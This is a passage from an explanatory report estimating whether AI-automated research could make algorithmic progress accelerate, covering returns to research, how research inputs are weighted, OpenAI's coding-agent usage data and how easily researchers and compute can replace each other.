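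They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, all the innovations they considered added up to a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

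On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of the larger figure. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352. Rebalancing model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, after researchers found that following the earlier Kaplan scaling laws meant training on too little data.

This means that some of the past "algorithmic progress" measured by the residual may be a delayed benefit of more compute. If a laboratory switches to transformers, invents nothing more and keeps buying chips, its algorithms appear to improve every year relative to LSTMs, because each larger model gains more from the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers.

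The experiments directly show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its size at the frontier is much less certain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. When the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gains.

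### What happens if compute stops growing

Whether algorithms can keep improving capability with a fixed stock of chips depends on how A and T combine. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast the usual formula, C = A × T, with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them.

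| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both double | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Both double again | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Only A doubles | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Both formulas fit the data perfectly while algorithms and compute grow together. Their predictions differ only when compute stops growing, which is the case that matters for self-sustaining acceleration. Under the second formula, further algorithmic progress then adds nothing to capability, so the feedback loop stops.

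Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic reading of the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve models at a fixed size. The historical pattern would then reflect researchers' priorities rather than a limit on what they could find.

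This is plausible, but researchers have always had an incentive to find such methods. Universities and developers of small models have long worked with tight compute budgets, yet they have not found gains as large as those at the frontier. Ho similarly considers a large supply of such gains unlikely, because researchers would probably have found them already. However, Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data. This suggests that laboratories can make progress without larger training runs, at least for a while.

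### From algorithmic efficiency to capability

The remaining parameter is v, the effect of better algorithms on capability. Nobody can double A in an experiment and record the effect, so Cunningham and colleagues use training compute, T, as a substitute. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Because they define C as the exponential of the ECI, this slope is the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute. If capability depends only on the product A × T, v must also be about 6.5.

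That inference fails if progress depends on scale. In the extreme formula, with A at 80 and T at 40, doubling compute would quadruple capability, while doubling A would leave it unchanged. We could not then infer the effect of better algorithms from the slope against compute.

The slope itself may also be too high, because a simple comparison across models from different years can attribute gains from better algorithms to compute. The average slope within the Llama families largely avoids this problem. It is only about 4 or 5 ECI points per log point, based on a rough conversion using the two models that anchor the ECI scale.

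A lower slope does not necessarily make acceleration less likely, because the slope is also used to estimate algorithmic progress. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year and training compute by 1.5 log points. With a slope of 6.5, compute accounts for 9.75 of those points and algorithms for 5.25, while with a slope of 4.5, compute accounts for 6.75 and algorithms for 8.25. The lower slope reduces v but raises the estimated growth of A by more than enough to offset this. A calibration that takes v from one dataset and the growth of A from another can fail to account for this connection, and so misjudge how much algorithms have contributed to capability.

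## Measuring researchers, experiment compute and inference compute

The return to research also depends on how fast research effort, R, has grown, but R has no natural unit. Within a year, a laboratory may double its staff, triple its experiment compute and start running thousands of coding agents. Combining these into the single growth rate that the model uses requires data and a weight for each input. For inference compute, growth figures began to appear only in 2026, and its weight is still unavailable.

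### Combining the inputs into one index

Cunningham and colleagues take the weights from laboratories' budgets. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million a year on researchers, $60 million on experiment compute and $10 million on inference compute. If the last million spent on researchers added more to research effort than the last million spent on experiment compute, the laboratory could get more research for the same total by moving money from experiment compute to salaries. Once it has found the cheapest combination, an extra dollar adds the same amount to research effort whichever input it buys. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $0.3 million, or 0.3% of the budget, and so raises research effort by 0.3%. The elasticity of research effort to each input therefore equals that input's share of spending, which here is 0.3 for researchers, 0.6 for experiment compute and 0.1 for inference compute.

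This argument assumes that doubling every input doubles R. The assumption is harmless because R is an index that nobody observes directly, and the exponent λ already accounts for any loss from duplicated work. Growth in research effort is then a weighted average:

growth of R = S_L × growth of L + S_E × growth of E + S_K × growth of K

L, E and K stand for human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute, and each S is the share of spending that goes to that input. If the laboratory doubles its researchers, triples its experiment compute and uses ten times as much inference compute, research effort grows by 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.10 log points, or about threefold.

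Budget shares can mislead if laboratories do not minimise cost. Laboratories order chips far in advance and need months to hire, so they may have too much of one input and too little of another. Suppose an extra dollar of experiment compute would add twice as much research effort as an extra dollar of anything else, but the laboratory can't get more chips. The true elasticities are then about 0.19 for researchers, 0.75 for experiment compute and 0.06 for inference compute, and the budget share of experiment compute understates its elasticity.

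Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers could still infer from a laboratory's budget what it believes each input is worth at the margin. This seems reasonable for staff and experiments, since laboratories have been choosing how much to spend on each for years, but it is less convincing for coding agents because their use changes from month to month.

Laboratories can move compute between uses quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, those models' chip allocation fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI reports that greater use by other models offset about 85% of the decline. Laboratories may therefore be able to correct a poor split of chips between experiments and agents sooner than a shortage of chips or staff.

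### Why spending data need a price index

Researchers could also estimate the growth of research effort from total R&D spending. Spending grows when input prices rise or when the laboratory buys more, so they would subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

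Such an index requires the same spending shares as before. Suppose spending triples in a year, pay per researcher rises by 20% and compute becomes 30% cheaper. If salaries and compute each make up half the budget, prices fall by 0.09 log points on average and research effort grows by 1.19 log points. If compute makes up 90% of the budget, prices fall by 0.30 log points and research effort grows by 1.40.

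The individual prices are also hard to define. A laboratory that pays more per person may be hiring better researchers, or it may be paying more for the same researchers after a bidding war. Only the second case is inflation. For compute, the price of a calculation is a poor guide to the cost of running agents, which also depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in simple operations grew 2.6-fold. An index based on the price per operation would miss much of the growth in inference compute.

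### Researchers

Cunningham and colleagues summarise Epoch AI's company data as showing that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They cite another estimate with the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. In log points, that is 0.69 to 1.10 a year.

These figures count all employees, but a laboratory that starts selling products also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If a company of 1,000 people with 500 researchers grows to 3,000 with 1,000 researchers, its headcount triples while its research staff only doubles. A laboratory's internal figures may not solve this problem. For example, OpenAI's statistics on agent use count everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A headcount also counts a new graduate the same as a senior scientist, so Cunningham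 and colleagues ask laboratories for figures by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

The weight on staff comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), who estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, assuming that staff tripled rather than doubled each year raises the growth of research effort by only 0.14 log points a year. The share may have changed since, because both compute budgets and pay have risen.

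### Experiment compute

Epoch AI calculated the 90% share for experiments at OpenAI by subtraction. It estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data. Producing synthetic data means running trained models, so part of the rest is inference compute.

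Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with the likely cost of training the models each company released. They estimated how many operations each training run took and how close the chips came to their peak speed, and put the rental price of a chip at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

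| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of the company's final training compute to it, but their 90% interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share for final training falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

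Cunningham and colleagues report that *The hidden cost of thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open language models. Final training therefore seems to take a minority of R&D compute at very different kinds of developers, but four cases are too few to explain the differences between them.

These percentages don't directly give the weight on experiment compute, because they leave out salaries. They also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

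The estimates also describe single periods of about a year, while the formula needs a growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year. Experiment compute grows at that rate only if experiments take a constant share of that capacity. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and if compute is getting cheaper, the growth in spending understates the growth in the amount of compute.

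OpenAI also counts experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Experiment counts cannot replace a measure of compute, because one experiment may use thousands of times as many chips as another.

### Inference compute

As late as September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on its own use of agents. In June, *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) the company's staff were generating. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new model family, gave the growth of internal coding inference as a share of research compute. The September and November reports added running time and the value of agent use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding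 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November figures.

| Indicator at OpenAI | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median output tokens, research staff | November 2025 to June 2026 | 56-fold growth |
| Internal coding inference as a share of research compute | Six months to July 2026 | 100-fold growth |
| Internal agentic token use | Six months to July 2026 | About 22-fold growth |
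| Agent workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
| Daily use per researcher at list prices, median | Mid-August; October 2026 | Over $600; $2,400 |
| Daily use per researcher at list prices, 90th percentile | Mid-August; October 2026 | Over $7,000; $23,000 |

The 100-fold growth is the closest available figure to the formula's input, but it is the growth of a share, and OpenAI did not give the level. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect research effort, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it greatly. If total research compute also grew over those six months, the amount of inference compute rose more than 100-fold.

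Token use grew much less, by about 22-fold. The two figures could still be consistent, because larger models use more compute per token and the token count may include teams outside research.

Running time is a less direct measure of compute. A large model uses more computing power per hour than a small one, and an agent waiting for a test to finish may use almost none. The ratio of agent to human workdays therefore does not measure the quantity of inference compute or its share of spending.

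The dollar figures form the longest series. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described OpenAI's chart of daily use by the median researcher as near zero in February, about $50 by April, $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated the recent pace by fitting growth curves whose rate can change at a breakpoint. The October figures match that pace only roughly. Use by the median researcher rose 62% from September, while use at the 90th percentile rose 105%. Monthly doubling would multiply use more than 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't go on for long with a limited supply of chips.

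Total spending depends on the mean per researcher rather than the median, and heavy users raise the mean considerably. In October, the top 10% of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day, which contributes at least $2,300 to the mean. The next 40% each used at least $2,400 a day, which contributes at least another $960. The mean was therefore at least $3,260 a day.

### List prices are not costs

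These amounts are what outside customers would have paid for the same use. OpenAI's own cost of running the models may be much lower, because its prices may also cover training, salaries and profit. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI cannot sell the capacity the agents use or devote it to experiments. Economists count that lost alternative as part of the cost, so if customers would have bought the capacity, the true cost could be close to the list price.

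List prices also distort comparisons over time. A million output tokens cost $30 on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and $6 on Luna, the smallest. If a researcher switches from Luna to Sol and generates the same number of tokens, the value of that output at list prices rises fivefold, whether or not Sol needs five times as much compute. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI named the move to more expensive models as one possible reason for the October increase, along with more activity, changes in how the models behave, and changes to the software that runs the agents.

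If costs were always the same fraction of list prices, using list prices would give the right growth rate but the wrong weight. If that fraction were one-fifth, for example, the median researcher's $2,400 a day of inference would cost OpenAI $480, and inference would be a much smaller share of the research budget.

In its November report, OpenAI also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. This comparison alone isn't enough to determine the weight, because the total must also include experiment compute.

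A survey in the same report suggests that agents are valuable to researchers, but it doesn't give the weight either. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents. This measures the value of having agents at all, but the weight depends on the value of slightly more inference compute, which may be small even if having agents is very valuable.

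### How much the missing share matters

The calculated growth of research effort depends strongly on inference's share of spending. Suppose that researchers and experiment compute both triple every year, which is 1.10 log points, and that inference compute grows 100-fold in six months, an annual rate of 9.21 log points. Because researchers and experiment compute grow equally fast, the split of spending between them doesn't affect the result. With a 1% share for inference, research effort grows by 0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 9.21 = 1.18 log points a year, or 3.3-fold. With a 10% share, it grows by 0.90 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 9.21 = 1.91 log points, or 6.8-fold.

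These rates hold only at the moment when inference has the given share. If prices stay constant, an input that grows 100-fold can't keep a 10% share of spending for the whole six months. To end at 10%, it must have started at about 0.2%, and for most of the period it had little effect on research effort. The average growth rate over the six months is therefore lower:

| Inference's share of spending at the end | Annual growth of research effort at the end (log points) | Average annual rate over the six months (log points) |
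|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.91 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 3.53 | 1.80 |

Inference compute can grow enormously from a very small base without adding much research effort. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, much slower growth has a greater effect. At a 30% share, tripling inference compute in a year adds 0.33 log points to research effort, more than three times what 100-fold growth adds at a 1% share.

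The formula also leaves out how well the models use inference compute, since it counts only the amount. Elsewhere in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a power of capability. On that assumption, switching to a better model raises research effort even if the laboratory uses the same chips. The size of this effect again depends on inference's share of spending.

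That share was probably close to zero before coding agents came into wide use, so researchers can estimate the growth of research effort in those years from staff and experiment compute alone. If both roughly tripled each year, how spending was divided between them has little effect on the estimate.

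## Estimating the return to research from past progress

Researchers can estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most published estimates use this shortcut or a statistical refinement of it. For AI, most central estimates lie between about 1 and 2, but their error ranges are too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

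### The growth-ratio shortcut

On a balanced growth path, the push from rising effort cancels the drag from harder ideas, so λg_R = βg_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency. Dividing both sides by βg_R gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If efficiency triples every year (1.10 log points) while effort doubles (0.69), r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. Although r is defined in terms of cumulative effort, the growth rate of effort itself can be used on a balanced path, because when effort grows steadily, its cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate.

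The shortcut gives only the ratio, so it can indicate whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Suppose r is 1.25, AI systems do all the research, and effort rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 7% less time than the last if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, but 13% less if λ is 1 and β is 0.8.

Irregular growth could make it possible to estimate the two exponents, λ and β, separately, but growth in many records is too smooth. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) examined the data Bloom and colleagues used on American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. The two series rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

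A more basic weakness of the shortcut is that dividing one growth rate by another produces a number for any two growing series, whether or not one causes the other. In the same data, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues obtained a similar value, 0.25, with a full statistical model, but they could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that research effort had no effect on productivity.

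### Statistical alternatives and the chess test

Erdil and colleagues compare the shortcut with three other methods. Linear regression takes logarithms of Jones's equation and fits the result to frequent measurements of A, but it fails if A stops growing or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. Maximum likelihood adds a model of random variation in progress, then finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. It works best of the four if the data are plentiful and the model of random variation is right. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over the parameters and updates it with the available data, even a single observation. With so little data, the starting distribution strongly affects the answer.

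Computer chess was the only software field with enough data for maximum likelihood estimation. The open-source program Stockfish has a long record of playing strength, which the researchers converted into 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Their model also allowed for sudden jumps in efficiency, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

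The best fit for Stockfish had a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth (55% a year) by testing growth (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. If the fitted value is right, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish was far from a balanced path.

Unlike the productivity data, the chess data show a link between effort and progress (p = 0.004). When the researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of the record, it predicted the rest slightly better than a model without research effort. But they could not establish the direction of causation. People may run more tests when a project looks promising, so progress may increase effort as well as result from it.

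For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress, so they used Bayesian inference. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r by the shortcut | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
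| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The starting distribution for r had a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, so even one observation narrowed it greatly. However, the researchers chose starting assumptions that typically produce steady growth in both series, which helps to explain why most of the medians lie near the shortcut's values. With one observation per field, they also could not check whether Jones's equation fits.

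The separate exponents remained very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, with a median of 1.41. A value above one would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists expect it to less than double the speed because researchers duplicate each other's work.

### People alone, or people and compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same Bayesian method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

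Paper counts miss much of the work behind language models. The transformer relies on residual connections, for example, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owed much to computer vision. Papers also don't record how much computing power researchers had. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, which combines the staff and compute of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put growth at 0.85 log points a year for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. Research effort then grew by

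0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.15 log points a year

and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. Including compute lowers the estimate because compute grew faster than staff. The exact weight matters little: across the range that Ho and Whitfill consider plausible, 0.59 to 0.75, r only moves between 0.99 and 0.93.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters much more. The table below combines their input figures with several published rates of algorithmic progress.

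| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | r with staff alone | r with staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| 6-fold | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 |

The most recent estimate, Tadepalli's 1.07, measures effort by staff alone. It divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by staff growth of 0.86. The efficiency figure is pooled from four sources, with most emphasis on the falling cost of running models. With compute included, effort grew by 1.15 log points, which would give an estimate of 0.80. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute because the model covers only what AI labour adds to research. Tadepalli also warns that the growth rates come from different periods.

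Eth and Davidson reached their range of 1 to 4 by judgement. They started from the Bayesian estimates above and a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. The rough figure is suggested by the median type of algorithm becoming 28% more efficient each year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They then allowed r to be up to twice as high because other improvements, such as post-training, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They thought new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. They had no direct measurements for either adjustment.

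Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2. It starts from computer vision and includes their adjustments for capability gains and fixed experiment compute, which cancel out at their central values of 2 and 0.5.

| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Publishing researchers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
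| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | Mostly numbers of researchers | none given | 1 to 4 (judgement) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | Numbers of researchers | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
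| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

### Why most of the ranges include one

In AI, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly two- to threefold a year. The ratio of their growth rates, r, is therefore close to one, and a small error can move it across that threshold. An estimate of 1.2 shows that r exceeds one only if we can rule out a true value more than about 17% lower. The evidence is much less precise than that. The usual historical estimate of efficiency growth in text prediction has a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.85 log points a year. Even if research effort grew by exactly 1.15 log points a year, r could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.61.

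The paper-based range for language models lies entirely above one, but it leaves out uncertainty about whether papers are the right measure of effort. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead gives 0.96. That measure is also biased, because it omits the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, including them would reduce the measured growth of effort and raise r.

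One is also the right threshold for r only if u × v equals one.

### Gains that growing compute made possible

All the estimates for AI come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they may not hold for a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson raise this as an objection to their own estimate. More chips allowed more and larger experiments, so a ratio based on the number of researchers may reflect gains that those researchers could not have made without the extra compute.

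Counting experiment compute as part of research effort corrects the historical ratio, but a forecast must then also account for compute that no longer grows. Ho and Whitfill use the same kind of formula as Davidson and Houlden, but with a labour exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.5. With compute fixed, the relevant comparison is therefore between a third of r and one. A third of r is 0.63 for their paper-based estimate for language models and 0.32 for the estimate based on OpenAI.

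The right adjustment depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI laboratories.

Growing compute may also have made new ideas easier to find. Each time laboratories could train larger models, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns to research might diminish faster than in the past.

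One of Tadepalli's four sources suggests how large this effect could be. Among the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied, those that save the same proportion of compute at every scale made training only about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is 0.09 log points a year, and dividing it by Tadepalli's staff growth gives an r of about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, because a laboratory that already has many chips would get the full benefit of any new algorithm that works at that scale, even if it never added more.

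Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed for every useful experiment were inversely proportional to A, doubling A would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips could run, and there would be no need to reduce r.

But this works only if useful experiments can stay the same size while the best models improve. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers may need to test ideas at close to the scale of a frontier training run. Such runs use whatever compute is available, so better algorithms would produce more capable models but not allow more experiments.

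Eth and Davidson also argue that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This gives the argument some support, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of several new methods will perform best at that scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for instance, was much smaller in small models.

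AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. And they could concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts or better software for connecting models to tools. After weighing the objection and these replies, Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r to about 0.5 to 2.

Historical data are poorly suited to resolving this disagreement because staff and compute grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much algorithmic progress they make. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could run such tests at the frontier, since a single test may need as much compute as training a leading model.

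## Whether researchers and experiment compute can replace each other

A laboratory that automates its research could add AI researchers much faster than it could add chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Such companies now employ thousands. But if every advance needs experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of them, most of those AI researchers would add very little.

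The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and experiment compute can replace each other. Research needs both inputs when σ is near zero, but when σ is above one, more of either can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

### What the elasticity implies

Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With L for research labour and E for experiment compute, research effort is

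R = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the simple product E^γ × L^(1−γ), which Davidson and Houlden use. The table shows what happens if both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and a laboratory then adds labour but no chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
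|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 4.48 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.82. Adding labour alone can never more than double research effort.

The effect of further labour on research effort changes as labour increases. In all five cases, the elasticity of research effort to labour starts at 0.5. After a tenfold increase in labour, it falls to 0.09 if σ is 0.5 and rises to 0.76 if σ is 2. A measurement of u, the effect of capability on research effort, could therefore go out of date quickly once AI labour becomes abundant.

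Whitfill and Wu apply this to an AI system that can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above one, progress accelerates without limit when r is above one, as in the simplest model. With σ below one, unlimited acceleration requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then make progress accelerate without limit. Progress could still speed up temporarily with σ below one, and the speed-up could be large if the ceiling is high.

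Before anyone had estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research, sceptics borrowed a value of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the range of such economic estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. It also gives reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. The underlying studies often cover changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research might change it by several orders of magnitude. They account for additional workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around an input that has become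 plentiful, while AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages over that period. If σ is zero, a cost-minimising laboratory responds to a halving of this relative price by keeping the same amount of compute per researcher, so the share of its budget spent on compute falls. If σ is one, it doubles compute per researcher and that share stays the same. If σ is two, it quadruples compute per researcher and the share rises. On logarithmic scales, σ is the slope of compute per researcher against the ratio of wages to compute prices.

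They had to piece the data together:

- Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and include staff outside research.
- Training compute came from Epoch AI's list of notable models. If a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's figure.
- For research compute, they assumed one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.
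- Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- Compute prices were cloud rental rates per operation for the chips each company was probably using.

This gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The regression allows for permanent differences between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time. Compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, and σ came out at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the guessed data. Taken at face value, this estimate means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

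### Why larger frontier models reverse the result

The first version of the regression treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. But if researchers must test ideas near the scale of the best models, experiments must grow as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version that replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. Elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make each input indispensable.

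The result reverses because the two versions use different prices. In both, laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One version uses the price of an operation, which fell. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it in place of something else. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If the compute for one experiment grows tenfold while the price per operation halves, the experiment costs five times as much. Buyers who spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive apparently can't replace it with something else.

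Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Variant | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
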